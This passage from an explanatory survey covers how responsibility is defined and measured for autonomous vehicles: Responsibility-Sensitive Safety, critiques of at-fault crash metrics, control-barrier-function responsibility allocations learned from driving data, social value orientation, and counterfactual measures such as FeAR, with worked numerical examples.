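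- *A Right-of-Way Based Strategy to Implement Safe and Efficient Driving* (2019) simulated junctions without traffic lights and measured average delay and the number of cars that got through. The researchers considered the original RSS too conservative and reported a better balance between safety and efficiency with their own strategy, which is based on right of way.

Both comparisons are about efficiency and come from people proposing an alternative to RSS. They don't show how many crashes RSS would prevent among human drivers who ignore it.

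### Avoiding blame or avoiding crashes

A car that only has to show it was not responsible might not try to avoid crashes that are other people's fault. Geisslinger writes that "first investigations" point to this danger in planners that rely on responsibility alone, but the cited source is a 2022 press article by J. Yoshida on whether robotaxis should avoid crashes or blame, not experimental evidence.

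The safety researcher Phil Koopman argues this in more detail in *The AV Blame Game* (2022). A self-driving vehicle that had twice as many crashes as human drivers would be twice as dangerous, even if it could be proved in court that every crash was someone else's fault. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, he suggests how this could happen. Drivers used to human braking might often rear-end a robotaxi that brakes unexpectedly or harder than people do.

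Koopman criticizes the use of at-fault crashes as a safety measure, not RSS specifically. Supporters of the measure argue that a company shouldn't look bad because of crashes it didn't cause, and that there might be far fewer crashes if all cars were robotaxis and none were ever at fault. Koopman replies that companies work on what they measure, so leaving out other people's mistakes weakens the incentive to drive defensively. The companies also hold most of the evidence and have good reason to blame others. After two of its robotaxis hit the same vehicle during a single tow, one company blamed the tow truck for carrying the vehicle "improperly", then later recalled its robotaxis to fix the problem.

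Mobileye's answer is the fifth rule, which applies when another driver has failed to respond properly in a dangerous situation. If the ego vehicle has a safe way out, taking it becomes part of its own proper response. A car that could have avoided the crash and didn't is therefore responsible, even though someone else created the danger. Unlike the Munich planner, RSS also does not discount a rule-breaker's safety.

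In some cases, RSS is stricter than the companies Koopman criticises, which is a good answer to the claim that it lets a car ignore other people's mistakes. Koopman describes a robotaxi that turned left in front of a speeding car. The company said the other driver was mostly at fault. RSS uses the other car's actual speed, not the speed limit, to calculate the safe distance. If that car was too close to stop in time, then under RSS the robotaxi should have waited and would be responsible.

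But the duty to take evasive action applies only if a manoeuvre would avoid the collision completely and restore a safe distance. If the ego vehicle could only reduce the impact from 15 m/s to 5 m/s, the fifth rule doesn't require it to do so, although a planner that minimises risk would treat that reduction as a large benefit. The manoeuvre also has to work if the other driver carries on as before.

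Unnecessary braking is a harder case. RSS limits how hard the car in front may brake but does not require a reason for braking. If someone is following too closely, the fifth rule obliges the robotaxi to restore a safe gap where it can, perhaps by changing lanes, so braking for no reason would count against it. In dense traffic, the robotaxi may be unable to restore the gap. If it then brakes for no reason and is hit, only the driver behind is responsible under RSS. This is very close to Koopman's example, and people also follow most closely in dense traffic.

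A planner could deal with this by penalizing needless braking separately. To check whether this works, Koopman would report total harm per mile alongside a measure based on blame. If at-fault crashes fell while total harm stayed the same, the vehicles would mostly have shifted blame to human drivers.

### Standards and products

The engineering association IEEE (2022) published an international standard, IEEE 2846, which defines a minimum set of foreseeable scenarios and reasonable assumptions about other road users' behaviour for developers of safety models to consider. One such assumption is how hard the car in front might brake. The standard is not specific to RSS, and IEEE's *Working Group Materials* describe how several safety models use such assumptions.

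In April 2025, IEEE published IEEE 3321, a guide to applying the standard (IEEE, 2025). An amendment to the standard, IEEE 2846a, followed in May 2026 and covers more scenarios and kinds of road user, according to IEEE's *ADS Behavioral Safety Status Report* (2026).

RSS remains mainly a Mobileye technology. Volkswagen's self-driving ID. Buzz van uses Mobileye's "RSS-based driving policy", according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *MOIA's L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year*. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Mobileye, VW Gearing Up for 100,000 AVs by 2033* reports that about 100 of these vans were being tested in cities including Oslo, Munich and Los Angeles, and that driverless operation in the United States was planned for the second half of 2026. In May 2026, Mobileye's *AV Safety* page announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had certified its safety approach for vehicles that need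 no human driver within a defined area or set of conditions. The certificate covers Mobileye's wider safety management, so it doesn't establish whether the distances and reaction times in RSS are right.

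## Learning from driving data how road users share collision avoidance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety specifies in advance who must brake and how hard. But drivers also share the work of avoiding collisions in unwritten ways. When two cars have to swap lanes just before a motorway exit, one drops back, and no traffic rule determines which. Some researchers have tried to learn this division from recorded driving. They express it as a responsibility allocation, γ, a set of numbers describing how road users divide the necessary braking and steering.

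γ determines who has to act to avoid a collision, and it usually enters the driving software as part of a constraint. Unlike the discount in the Munich planner, it does not change how much anyone's injury counts.

### A limit on how fast safety may fall

The constraint comes from a control barrier function. This is a function h of the traffic state that is positive when the situation is safe and zero at the edge of safety. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, allow h to fall, but more slowly the closer it gets to zero:

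dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

Suppose a car comes round a bend at 10 m/s and finds a stationary car 24 m ahead. Let h be the gap minus the distance the car covers in one second, which gives 14 m, and let α(h) be 0.5h. If the driver keeps the same speed, h falls by 10 m per second, but the condition allows it to fall by at most α(h), which is 7 m per second. Each 1 m/s² of braking slows the fall by 1 m per second, so the car has to brake at 3 m/s² or more. If the gap were 30 m, h could fall by 10 m per second and the car would not need to brake yet.

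The rate at which h may fall shrinks to zero at the edge of the safe states, so a car that starts in a safe state and meets the condition stays safe. Earlier versions of the condition often did not let h fall at all. In the example, the car would then have to brake at 10 m/s², and no car could ever get closer to the one ahead.

A safety filter applies this condition to the planner's commands. It takes the desired control u_des, such as an acceleration, and finds the nearest one that satisfies the condition:

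minimise (u − u_des)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

If the planner in the example requests an acceleration of 1 m/s², the filter makes the car brake at 3 m/s² instead, but it leaves a request to brake at 4 m/s² unchanged. Ames and colleagues tested the approach on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. The cruise control brings the car to its set speed unless a slower car is in the way.

### Splitting the braking between two drivers

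If a car coming the other way down a narrow street replaces the stationary car, and both cars are travelling at 5 m/s, they are still closing at 10 m/s. Avoiding a collision therefore still takes 3 m/s² of braking, but two drivers can now supply it.

The ego vehicle could assume the worst. If the other driver might accelerate at 2 m/s², it would have to brake at 5. A car that always did this would be safe but extremely timid. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, instead give each road user a separate constraint, which together they call a responsibility-aware control barrier function:

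e_i + [α(h) + d] / N ≥ γ_i.

Here e_i is the effect of road user i's braking and steering on dh/dt, d is the rate at which h would change if nobody braked or steered, and N is the number of road users. In the example, d is −10, α(h) is 7 and N is 2, so each driver has to brake at 1.5 + γ_i or more, where a larger γ_i means more responsibility.

| γ for driver 1 | γ for driver 2 | Driver 1 brakes at | Driver 2 brakes at | Total |
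|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |
| −0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 m/s² | 2.4 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | 4.0 m/s² |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |

In the last row, each driver leaves too much to the other and they fall 1 m/s² short. Cosner and colleagues rule this out by requiring the γ values to add up to at least zero. The safety proof then takes only a few lines. Adding up the constraints of all the road users gives

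Σ e_i + α(h) + d ≥ Σ γ_i ≥ 0.

The terms Σ e_i + d are simply dh/dt, so dh/dt ≥ −α(h), which is the original condition.

When there is room to spare, γ divides up the freedom to accelerate instead of the work of avoiding a collision. If the cars were 36 m apart, h could fall at 13 m/s, which is 3 m/s faster than it does. With γ at zero, each driver could accelerate at up to 1.5 m/s². A driver with a γ of 0.9 could accelerate at only 0.6 m/s², and one with a γ of −0.9 at up to 2.4 m/s².

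The proof assumes that everyone does their share to avoid collisions, as does the collective guarantee in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. However, a learned γ should at least be closer to what drivers do.

### Fitting γ to recorded driving

To learn γ, Cosner and colleagues train a neural network on recorded traffic. Let c_i be the left-hand side of road user i's constraint. In the example, a driver who brakes at 2.4 m/s² has a c_i of 0.9. Training minimises

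‖γ‖ + λ₁ Σ max(0, γ_i − c_i) + λ₂ Σ max(0, −Σ γ_i) − λ₃ Σ γ_i,

where the outer sums run over the recorded moments. Each term has a separate purpose:

- The first keeps γ small, and so close to even sharing.
- The second penalises a γ that asks more of a driver than the driver did. For the driver with a c_i of 0.9, a γ of 1.2 adds a penalty of 0.3.
- The third penalises values that add up to less than zero.
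- The fourth rewards larger values.

The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ are 1, 10 and 0.01. The third term is only a penalty, so the network can still produce values that sum to slightly less than zero. The safety proof does not cover those cases.

The fourth term addresses an identification problem. A recording shows what a driver did but not why. A driver who brakes at 2.4 m/s² in the narrow street may be giving way or about to park. Cosner and colleagues ask whether the driver acted "because it wanted to" or "because it had to". The same braking fits either a low γ with a wish to slow down or a high γ without that wish.

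The researchers choose the γ that makes the recorded actions most probable. Suppose a driver has ten equally attractive actions, each with a probability of 10 per cent. If a higher γ rules out six, the remaining four each have a probability of 25 per cent. The chosen γ is therefore the strictest one that still permits everything the recorded drivers did. This has the practical advantage that the researchers don't need to know what the drivers wanted.

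Driving data does not show why drivers braked. The method attributes as much of the braking as possible to necessity. If most drivers slow down on a certain street to look for parking spaces, the network may learn that drivers there have a greater responsibility to give way.

### Boston traffic and 120 simulated drives

The training data came from the Boston Seaport part of nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. The network receives an image of the street layout and the relative positions and movements of two vehicles. To calculate h, Cosner and colleagues assume that each vehicle keeps its current speed and heading for one second, then take the smallest distance between the two during that second and subtract a margin of 0.4 m.

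The researchers treated all road users as vehicles, so the model contains no pedestrians. They also left out pairs whose headings differed by more than 100 degrees, because the data did not show the direction of each lane. This excluded oncoming traffic, so the network could not have learned how drivers share a narrow street.

The learned values look sensible. A driver has more responsibility towards a car in front than towards one behind, and a driver waiting at a junction has a great deal of responsibility towards a car already crossing it.

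Cosner and colleagues then used the constraint as a safety filter in 120 simulated drives of 10 seconds each. The simulated driver imitated human driving but accelerated by an extra 1 m/s², so that the filter would need to intervene. They compared the learned allocation with an even split and with the worst-case assumption.

| | Worst case | Even split | Learned γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human driving that breaks the constraint | 43.99% | 8.13% | 9.51% |
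| Safety violations in the simulation | 0.833% | 2.50% | 0.833% |
| Time off the road | 1.48% | 0.59% | 0.54% |
| Distance score | 290.21 | 309.21 | 307.84 |

The learned allocation matched the worst-case filter on safety and covered about 6 per cent more distance, which was the aim of the method. It had a violation in one drive out of 120, compared with three for the even split, but a difference of two drives could easily be chance. The even split also fitted the recorded human driving slightly better, so the improvement over the worst case came mostly from expecting other drivers to help avoid collisions, and much less from learning how much they help.

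### Using γ to analyse a crash

Cosner and colleagues also suggest using γ after a crash to check who had the larger share of collision avoidance and who failed to do their share. In the first of two collisions they analysed, one car was crossing a junction when another hit it from behind. The rear car had the higher γ for more than two seconds before the crash and broke its constraint several times, while the front car mostly kept to its own. They concluded that the rear driver was responsible, and most people would probably agree.

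Blame is harder to assign in the second crash, in which a car turned onto a road in front of another that was already driving along it. At first the turning car had the higher γ, but the values became similar once it had entered the lane. Both cars broke their constraints, but the car already on the road did so by far more just before the crash because it kept accelerating. Cosner and colleagues found the turn irresponsible but held the other driver "ultimately culpable". They acknowledge that their analysis is subjective and only one of many possible interpretations. Someone who gave more weight to the first mistake than to the last could use the same curves to blame the driver who turned.

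In *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that a learned γ cannot be used to assign responsibility for past events, because the model doesn't consider causation. In the first crash, for instance, the curves show that the rear driver did less than recorded drivers usually do, but they don't show that doing more would have prevented the collision. George and colleagues suggest training such models on a measure of causal responsibility that compares an action with an alternative.

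### Responsibility as willingness to give way

Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, define responsibility as a person's willingness to depart from what they wanted to do. Each road user has a desired control, and a shared safety filter changes everyone's controls at once. Leaving out some smaller terms, the filter solves

minimise Σ γ_i (u_i − u_i,des)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

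where the γ values lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A high γ makes it expensive to change a driver's plans, so that driver changes less.

In the narrow-street example, the two drivers must together supply 3 m/s² of braking, and each would rather keep a constant speed. If driver 1 has a γ of 0.8 and driver 2 has 0.2, the filter minimises 0.8b₁² + 0.2b₂² with b₁ + b₂ = 3. At the minimum, extra braking by either driver would increase the weighted sum at the same rate, so 1.6b₁ = 0.4b₂. Driver 2 therefore brakes four times as hard as driver 1, at 2.4 m/s² compared with 0.6 m/s².

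This is the same split as in the second row of the earlier table, but the numbers run the other way:

| | Driver 1 | Driver 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | 0.6 m/s² | 2.4 m/s² |
| γ in Cosner and colleagues | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| γ in Remy and colleagues | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A larger γ means more responsibility in Cosner et al. but less in Remy et al., so an engineer who used values from one system in the other would assign most of the braking to the wrong driver.

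Each driver's share depends on the geometry as well as on the γ values, which measure how reluctant each driver is to change plans. Suppose driver 2's braking has only half as much effect on safety as driver 1's, perhaps because driver 2's car is approaching at an angle. With the same weights as before, driver 1 now brakes at 1.5 m/s² and driver 2 at 3 m/s², and each contributes half of the required safety.

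In both systems, being responsible means acting to avoid a collision, which is nearly the opposite of being to blame for one. *Responsibility and Engagement* (2025), which studies robots moving among people, measures this kind of responsibility directly instead of learning it. If a robot and a pedestrian are heading straight for each other and only the pedestrian steps aside, the pedestrian has 100 per cent of the responsibility. If both give way equally, each has 50 per cent. If neither gives way and they collide, each has 0 per cent, though most people would say both were at fault.

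### Learning from two cars that swap lanes

Remy and colleagues learn γ from recorded driving. They start with a guess, calculate what the filter would make each driver do, and compare this with the recording. To improve the guess, they use a differentiable optimisation layer, a part of the program that solves the filter's problem and also calculates how the solution changes with γ. In the narrow street, raising driver 1's γ by 0.01 reduces that driver's braking by 0.03 m/s². If the recording shows driver 1 braking at 0.9 m/s² instead of 0.6, training moves γ from 0.8 towards 0.7. A neural network can be trained in this way to give γ for any relative position and speed.

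The method recovered the correct values of γ from artificial data in which Remy and colleagues had set them. For real drivers, they first had to decide what each driver wanted, so they wrote a formula by hand. In this formula, drivers steer towards the other lane more strongly the further along the road they are. A driver who is ahead wants to speed up, and one who is behind wants to maintain speed.

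The identification problem arises again here, because the result depends on the formula. Suppose a recording from the narrow street shows driver 1 braking at 0.6 m/s² and driver 2 at 2.4 m/s². If both wanted to keep going, driver 2 gave way far more. But if driver 2 was going to brake at 2.4 m/s² anyway to park, only driver 1 changed plans, so driver 1 has all the responsibility.

The recordings came from a driving simulator in which pairs of people had to swap lanes within a short distance. Remy and colleagues trained the model on different parts of the data:

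- In a single recording, one car started 3 m behind the other but was 2 m/s faster, and overtook it. The slower car had more responsibility at first, because it had to brake. After being overtaken, it had less, and the faster car had more.
- In recordings where the cars started side by side at the same speed, the model gave both drivers equal responsibility at all times, whatever their positions.
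- In recordings where a faster car came from behind and overtook, the faster car had less responsibility.
- Over the whole dataset, the result was similar, because faster cars from behind usually overtook instead of yielding.

In the second result, the model failed because either driver might go first and it averaged the two possibilities. If one driver usually supplies all 3 m/s² of braking, but it could be either of them, the average is 1.5 m/s² each, a rate at which neither driver brakes. A self-driving car that relied on this average would brake too little half the time and too much the other half.

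The last two results depend heavily on the recordings. In the Boston data, drivers had more responsibility towards cars in front of them. In the simulator, a driver coming from behind at a higher speed had less responsibility. The situations differ, since the simulator drivers were changing lanes and not following each other, but it would be unwise to treat either result as a general rule about who should give way.

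### A range of possible allocations

In *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, Remy, Chang and Leung (2026) address the averaging problem by learning a distribution over allocations instead of a single one. A neural network turns the cars' recent movements into a range of possible γ values, and the safety filter converts each value into braking or acceleration. In an artificial test, two road users met in a corridor, with their weights equally likely to be near 0.8 and 0.2 or the reverse. The model recovered both possibilities.

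They then trained it on 30,000 data points from a five-minute drone recording of one intersection in the INTERACTION dataset. At ten frames per second, the recording has only about 3,000 frames, so many of the data points are nearly the same as their neighbours. The model handles up to six cars at a time and uses 10 m/s, the highest speed in the scene, as the desired speed for all of them.

Nobody knows the true γ of a driver at an intersection, so the researchers tested their values indirectly, by using them to predict where the cars would be over the next second. The table compares two baselines with five versions of the model, which differ in the values that γ can take. One baseline predicts the controls directly, without γ, and the other assumes that everyone does what they want. A miss is a prediction that is wrong by more than 1 m at some point.

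| Method | Average error | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction, without γ | 0.140 m | 1.27% |
| Everyone follows their desired control | 0.406 m | 49.3% |
| γ without limits | 0.221 m | 9.31% |
| γ positive and adding up to 1 | 0.178 m | 10.1% |
| γ not below 0 | 0.185 m | 9.80% |
| γ not below a small negative limit | 0.216 m | 8.74% |
| γ between −1 and 1 | 0.209 m | 8.83% |

All five versions do much better than assuming that everyone does what they want, but that assumption is easy to beat at an intersection, where many cars have to slow down or wait. Direct prediction has about a seventh as many misses as the best version with γ. Remy and colleagues expect this because the filter restricts what the model can predict. They want a number that people can interpret more than they want the most accurate forecasts.

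The two versions with the lowest average error are the least useful for that purpose, because they gave every car the same γ in every situation. Most cars in the recording travelled at a nearly constant speed, so a model could achieve a low error by predicting hardly any acceleration, without accounting for who was giving way to whom. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that the γ values are right.

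The more flexible versions allow γ to be negative, which is hard to reconcile with the definition of responsibility. A negative γ rewards a driver for moving away from their desired control, even when safety doesn't require it. Negative values probably arise because the assumed desires are wrong. A driver who is creeping towards a junction may not want to travel at the assumed 10 m/s, and the model can only account for this by adjusting γ.

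To check whether the values made sense, the researchers looked at three cars at the intersection. The first was already crossing, the second was waiting for it, and the third was just arriving. The later a car arrived, the more responsibility it came to have. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the researchers judged it by intuition. The model also takes about 0.46 seconds to run, which is too slow for a planner that updates its trajectory several times a second.

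### How much a driver cares about others

Social value orientation is another number that researchers can learn from driving. It comes from psychology and describes how much weight people give to others' interests compared with their own. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, express it as an angle φ and assume that a driver maximises

cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other driver's reward.

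An egoistic driver has an angle of 0° and considers only their own reward. A prosocial driver, at 45°, gives equal weight to their own reward and the other driver's. An altruistic driver, at 90°, considers only the other driver's reward. A competitive driver, at −45°, wants to do better than the other driver and counts the other's gain as a loss.

Suppose a driver loses 2 points by letting another driver merge, and the other driver gains 3. The first driver makes room if 3 sin φ is greater than 2 cos φ. This is true when φ is above about 34°, so a prosocial driver would make room and an egoistic one would not.

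Schwarting and colleagues learned the rewards from recordings of an American motorway, then estimated the drivers' angles in 92 merges. They compared their predictions with a baseline in which drivers treated other cars as moving obstacles. Modelling the drivers as egoists who respond to each other reduced the prediction error by 5 per cent. Giving each driver the best fixed angle reduced it by 18 per cent, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25 per cent. Merging drivers were more competitive than the others.

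The updated angle predicts best but is harder to interpret as a character trait. In one merge, a driver appeared egoistic, then more prosocial while dropping back to let a car in, then egoistic again after closing the gap, all within seconds. The angle seems more likely to have reflected the manoeuvre than a change in the driver's values.

Social value orientation covers everything a driver might care about, including comfort and lost time, whereas γ only concerns the work of staying safe. A competitive driver who never lets anyone in may still brake reliably to avoid a collision. Remy and colleagues argue against treating the social value orientation angle as responsibility because doing so requires knowing what other drivers want, mixes safety with other goals, and assumes that people choose nearly the best action for their goals. The mixing of safety with other goals is a good reason to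 prefer γ. The need to know what other drivers want is also a problem for their own method, since they have to assume a desired control for every driver.

### When common practice is careless

A learned γ describes how drivers share collision avoidance, not how they should share it. George and colleagues note that such models are based on how people currently behave, and argue that self-driving vehicles, whose abilities differ from people's, require a new ethics of transport.

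There is still a good case for copying human drivers. Schwarting and colleagues argue that a self-driving car should behave as much like a human driver as possible, so that others can understand it and respond. They cite an analysis of Californian crashes involving self-driving vehicles. In 57 per cent of them, a human driver had rear-ended the self-driving vehicle, often because it did something the driver didn't expect. If everyone expects the faster car to go first in a lane swap, a car that follows the opposite rule creates a danger, even if that rule would work just as well where no convention existed.

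Copying human drivers is harder to defend when their usual practice puts the burden on someone who is more likely to get hurt. Suppose that avoiding a collision at a junction takes 3 m/s² of braking in total, and that nine out of ten drivers push in front of cyclists, leaving the cyclist to supply 2.4 m/s² while the driver supplies 0.6. With the tenth driver, the shares are reversed. A model that learned the average would assign 2.22 m/s² to the cyclist and 0.78 to the car. The total would still be 3 because the designers set the safety condition, rather than learning it from the data. But a self-driving car using this allocation would push in front of cyclists too, and would have less room to spare if one of them braked late. None of these models has yet learned from data on cyclists, though Remy and colleagues plan to include them.

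Cosner and colleagues' method has a different weakness. In its strictest form, it looks for the highest γ that every recorded driver satisfies, so a single careless driver could lower the standard for everyone in the same situation. The penalties they use in practice soften this effect, but a common bad habit, such as the tailgating in the German motorway recordings, would still lower γ.

Leung and colleagues propose supplementing recordings of driving with people's judgements of whether a manoeuvre was acceptable and what the driver should have done instead, since a recording alone may not show this. These judgements could differ from what drivers do. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) asked a representative sample of people in Germany how self-driving vehicles should behave in everyday traffic. Participants were willing to accept risks themselves for the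 benefit of other road users. It is easier to be generous in a survey than while driving, but the survey answers may be the better guide to how a car should be programmed.

A designer could also limit how far the data can change the allocation. In Cosner and colleagues' system, keeping the ego vehicle's γ at zero or above whenever it meets a cyclist would make the car do at least half the work of avoiding a collision, however people drive in the recordings. The network could still learn from them when the car should do more. The designer would have to base the limit on a judgement about what drivers owe cyclists, because driving data does not contain that judgement.

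## Measuring responsibility by comparing an action with an alternative

On the counterfactual view of causal responsibility, people are responsible for an outcome to the extent that acting differently would have changed it. A learned γ can't show whether a different action by one driver would have changed the outcome.

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, expressed this view as a number. An action's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

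1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome would depend on that action. Suppose an ambulance can't get down a narrow street because of parked cars, and any one of them would be enough to block it. If there is only one car, moving it would clear the street, so k is 0 and its driver's degree of responsibility is 1. If there are three, moving one makes no difference until the other two have gone. For each driver, k is then 2 and the degree of responsibility is 1/3.

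The alternative is obvious in this example because each driver could have parked elsewhere or not at all. Moving traffic has no neutral alternative. A driver at 14 m/s who neither brakes nor steers still covers 14 m in the next second, and stopping in the lane could be worse. George and colleagues point out that nobody on the road can choose not to act, which makes the existing measures of causal responsibility hard to apply. Anyone defining a measure for traffic therefore has to specify the comparison action.

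### Counting the moves left to someone else

In 2023, George and colleagues proposed a measure called feasible action-space reduction (FeAR). It is based on the idea that a road user who leaves another with fewer safe options is partly responsible for what happens to that person. They developed it in a grid world, where each road user can stay put or move one to four cells in any of four directions, which makes 17 possible moves. A move is feasible if it doesn't cause a collision.

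Each road user also has a prescribed move, which George and colleagues call the *move de rigueur*. It represents what the norms of the situation require, and nobody collides if everyone follows it. To find road user i's responsibility towards road user j:

1. Count the feasible moves left to j, given what everyone else actually did.
2. Replace i's move with i's prescribed move and count j's feasible moves again.
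3. Divide the reduction by the second count:

FeAR = (n_prescribed − n_actual) / n_prescribed.

The score runs from −1 to 1. George and colleagues call a road user with a positive score "assertive" and one with a negative score "courteous". A score of 1 means i has left j with no feasible move.

In their simplest example, two cars are in a single lane, with car 2 ahead of car 1 and one free cell between them. Car 1 has two free cells behind it, and the road ahead of car 2 is clear. The prescribed move is to stay put. If car 1 does so, car 2 has six feasible moves: one cell back, staying put, and one to four cells forward. If car 1 instead moves one cell forward, car 2 can no longer move back and has five feasible moves, so car 1's score is (6 − 5) / 6 = 0.17. If car 1 moves one cell back, car 2 has seven feasible moves and car 1's score is −0.17.

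FeAR could supply the formula that the Munich planner lacks for room to act, because it compares both road users' options.

### Changing the prescribed move

The score depends on the norm as much as on the driving. The table shows the cars' scores towards each other under three norms if both move one cell forward.

| Prescribed move for both cars | Car 1's score | Car 2's score |
|---|---|---|
| Stay put | (6 − 5) / 6 = 0.17 | (4 − 5) / 4 = −0.25 |
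| One cell forward | (5 − 5) / 5 = 0 | (5 − 5) / 5 = 0 |
| Two cells forward | (4 − 5) / 4 = −0.25 | (6 − 5) / 6 = 0.17 |

The same moves by two cars can be judged differently depending on what the cars should be doing. If they should be waiting, car 1 is crowding the car in front and car 2 is making room. If they should be moving faster, car 1 is holding back as a courtesy and car 2 is in the way.

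A road user who makes the prescribed move always scores 0, regardless of how it affects others, so whoever sets the norms decides which actions carry no responsibility. George and colleagues suggest that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety could supply some of these norms. A driver who departed from the proper response in a way that gave others more room would then get a negative score, even though the departure would count as a failure under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

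### Options and outcomes

Suppose staying put is again the norm, and car 1 moves forward while car 2 moves back, so they collide in the cell between them. Car 1's score is 0.17 and car 2's is 0.25. Either car could have prevented the collision by staying put, so k is 0 for both, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure.

Both measures are counterfactual, but Chockler and Halpern's is about the collision, while FeAR is about the options each car left the other. Car 2 still had five safe moves but made an unsafe one. A companion score, the share of a road user's options that the others have left open, is 0.83 for car 2, which makes it mainly responsible for its own part in the crash.

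FeAR counts every move equally, which is a serious simplification. Losing the chance to brake usually puts a driver in much more danger than losing the chance to speed up, yet each loss reduces the count by one.

The two measures also treat additional people differently. In the ambulance example, more parked cars mean less responsibility for each driver. George and colleagues describe a junction where car 2 is caught between car 1, coming up quickly behind, and car 3, crossing in front. Car 1's score towards car 2 is 0.7. If car 3 waits instead of crossing, car 1's score falls to 0.4, although car 1 has done the same thing. Car 2 now has more possible moves, so car 1 removes a smaller share of them. This makes some sense, because crowding someone who is already hemmed in does more harm, but it also means that a third driver's decision can raise a driver's score.

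High scores don't require a crash, either. George and colleagues generated 10,000 random arrangements of four cars in a lane and looked for the one in which the cars influenced each other most. In that arrangement, no cars collided, and three were moving at top speed, each leaving fewer options for the car in front and more room for any car behind.

### From a grid to continuous motion

In 2025, George and colleagues extended the measure to continuous movement. In their version, a road user's action is an acceleration in any direction, up to a maximum strength, held constant for a short period. The program divides the possible accelerations into small ranges and counts a range as feasible only if every acceleration in it avoids a collision. The formula is the same as before, except that it uses the total size of the feasible ranges instead of the number of feasible moves.

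In one example of the calculation, a robot makes a U-turn in front of a pedestrian, who slows down to let it pass. The prescribed action for both is to keep the same speed and direction. The robot reduces the pedestrian's feasible actions by 30 per cent, so its score is 0.3. The pedestrian increases the robot's feasible actions by 10 per cent, so the pedestrian's score is −0.1.

George and colleagues then worked through twelve cases with the same norm. The table shows some of them.

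| Situation | Scores |
|---|---|
| A accelerates towards B, who is ahead and speeding up | A 0.5, B −0.1 |
| A accelerates towards B, who is ahead and slowing slightly; they collide | A 0.5, B 0.2 |
| A slows down while crossing B's path | A 0.1 |
| A speeds up while crossing B's path | A −0.2 |
| A and B accelerate past each other on separate paths | A 0.2, B 0.1 |

In the collision, the score attributes 20 per cent of A's crash to B and half of B's crash to A. George and colleagues suggest that such figures could help to divide the cost of damage, since the split can differ for each vehicle. In the crossing cases, the road user who slows down is the assertive one, because slowing keeps them in the other's way for longer. A measure such as time to collision can't be used in the last case, because it is undefined when paths don't meet.

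They also tested the measure as a guide to future actions, in an invented scene with eight road users, four of whom have to pass each other in a circle. One of the four chooses an acceleration by calculating its score towards each of the other seven. It can minimise the average score or, following Rawls, the highest one, and these two options can lead to very different movements. The Munich planner's designers faced the same problem when combining several people's risks into one cost.

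As a responsibility term, FeAR would add a cost when the ego vehicle restricted other people. Unlike the Munich discount, it would not reduce anyone's protection because of how they had behaved. However, the method is too slow for a planner to use while driving. In the eight-person scene, George and colleagues also assumed that the road user predicted everyone else's actions correctly.

### When two people block the same moves

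The individual score fails when either of two people's actions would be enough to cause the outcome. Suppose two cars accelerate from opposite sides towards a stationary car between them, which has no safe action left. If the left-hand car had stayed where it was, the right-hand car would still have hit the one in the middle, and vice versa, so each moving car scores 0. Chockler and Halpern's measure handles this case better. It gives each moving car a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because only one other change is needed before the outcome depends on that car.

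George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, returned to the grid world to solve this problem. They replace the actions of a whole group with prescribed moves at once, then recount the other person's options. In their main example, a robot crosses the path of seven pedestrians. The robot and one pedestrian block the same two moves of a second pedestrian. If the second pedestrian would otherwise have six moves, the robot and the first pedestrian score (6 − 4) / 6 = 0.33 as a group, although each scores 0 alone.

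The researchers distinguish several kinds of influence. An agent with solo influence restricts another agent's options without help. Agents with coupled influence, such as the robot and the pedestrian, restrict another agent's options only in combination. An agent with mediated influence has no effect alone but adds to the effect of others.

A simple way to close the gap would be to hold everyone nearby responsible, but that would include people who had no effect. George and colleagues instead use an algorithm that works outwards from the strongest influences:

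1. It removes everyone who gave the affected person more room.
2. It looks for individuals who restrict that person, then for pairs, then for larger groups, and puts those it finds in the top tier.
3. It looks for people who add to the effect of the top tier, puts them in the next one, and continues until nobody adds anything.

The robot restricts three of the seven pedestrians according to the individual scores and all seven according to the group scores. The tiers ranked people in nearly the same order as Shapley values, a standard way to divide a joint result by averaging what each person adds to every possible group. In the earlier example with the score of 0.33, the robot and the pedestrian would each have a Shapley value of 0.17. Unlike the tiers, Shapley values give each person a share, but the number of combinations to check doubles with every additional person.

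To find out how often individual scores miss someone, the researchers simulated three kinds of traffic with eight road users each and examined 250 cases of each kind. Group effects were most common when everyone crossed a junction aggressively and least common when everyone moved at random. They also became rarer as people moved further apart. Individual scores are therefore least reliable in crowded, aggressive traffic, where disputes about responsibility are most likely. The simulated road users followed fixed policies and did not respond to each other, so the results are weak evidence of how often these effects occur among real drivers.

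### Responsibility as a signal for prediction

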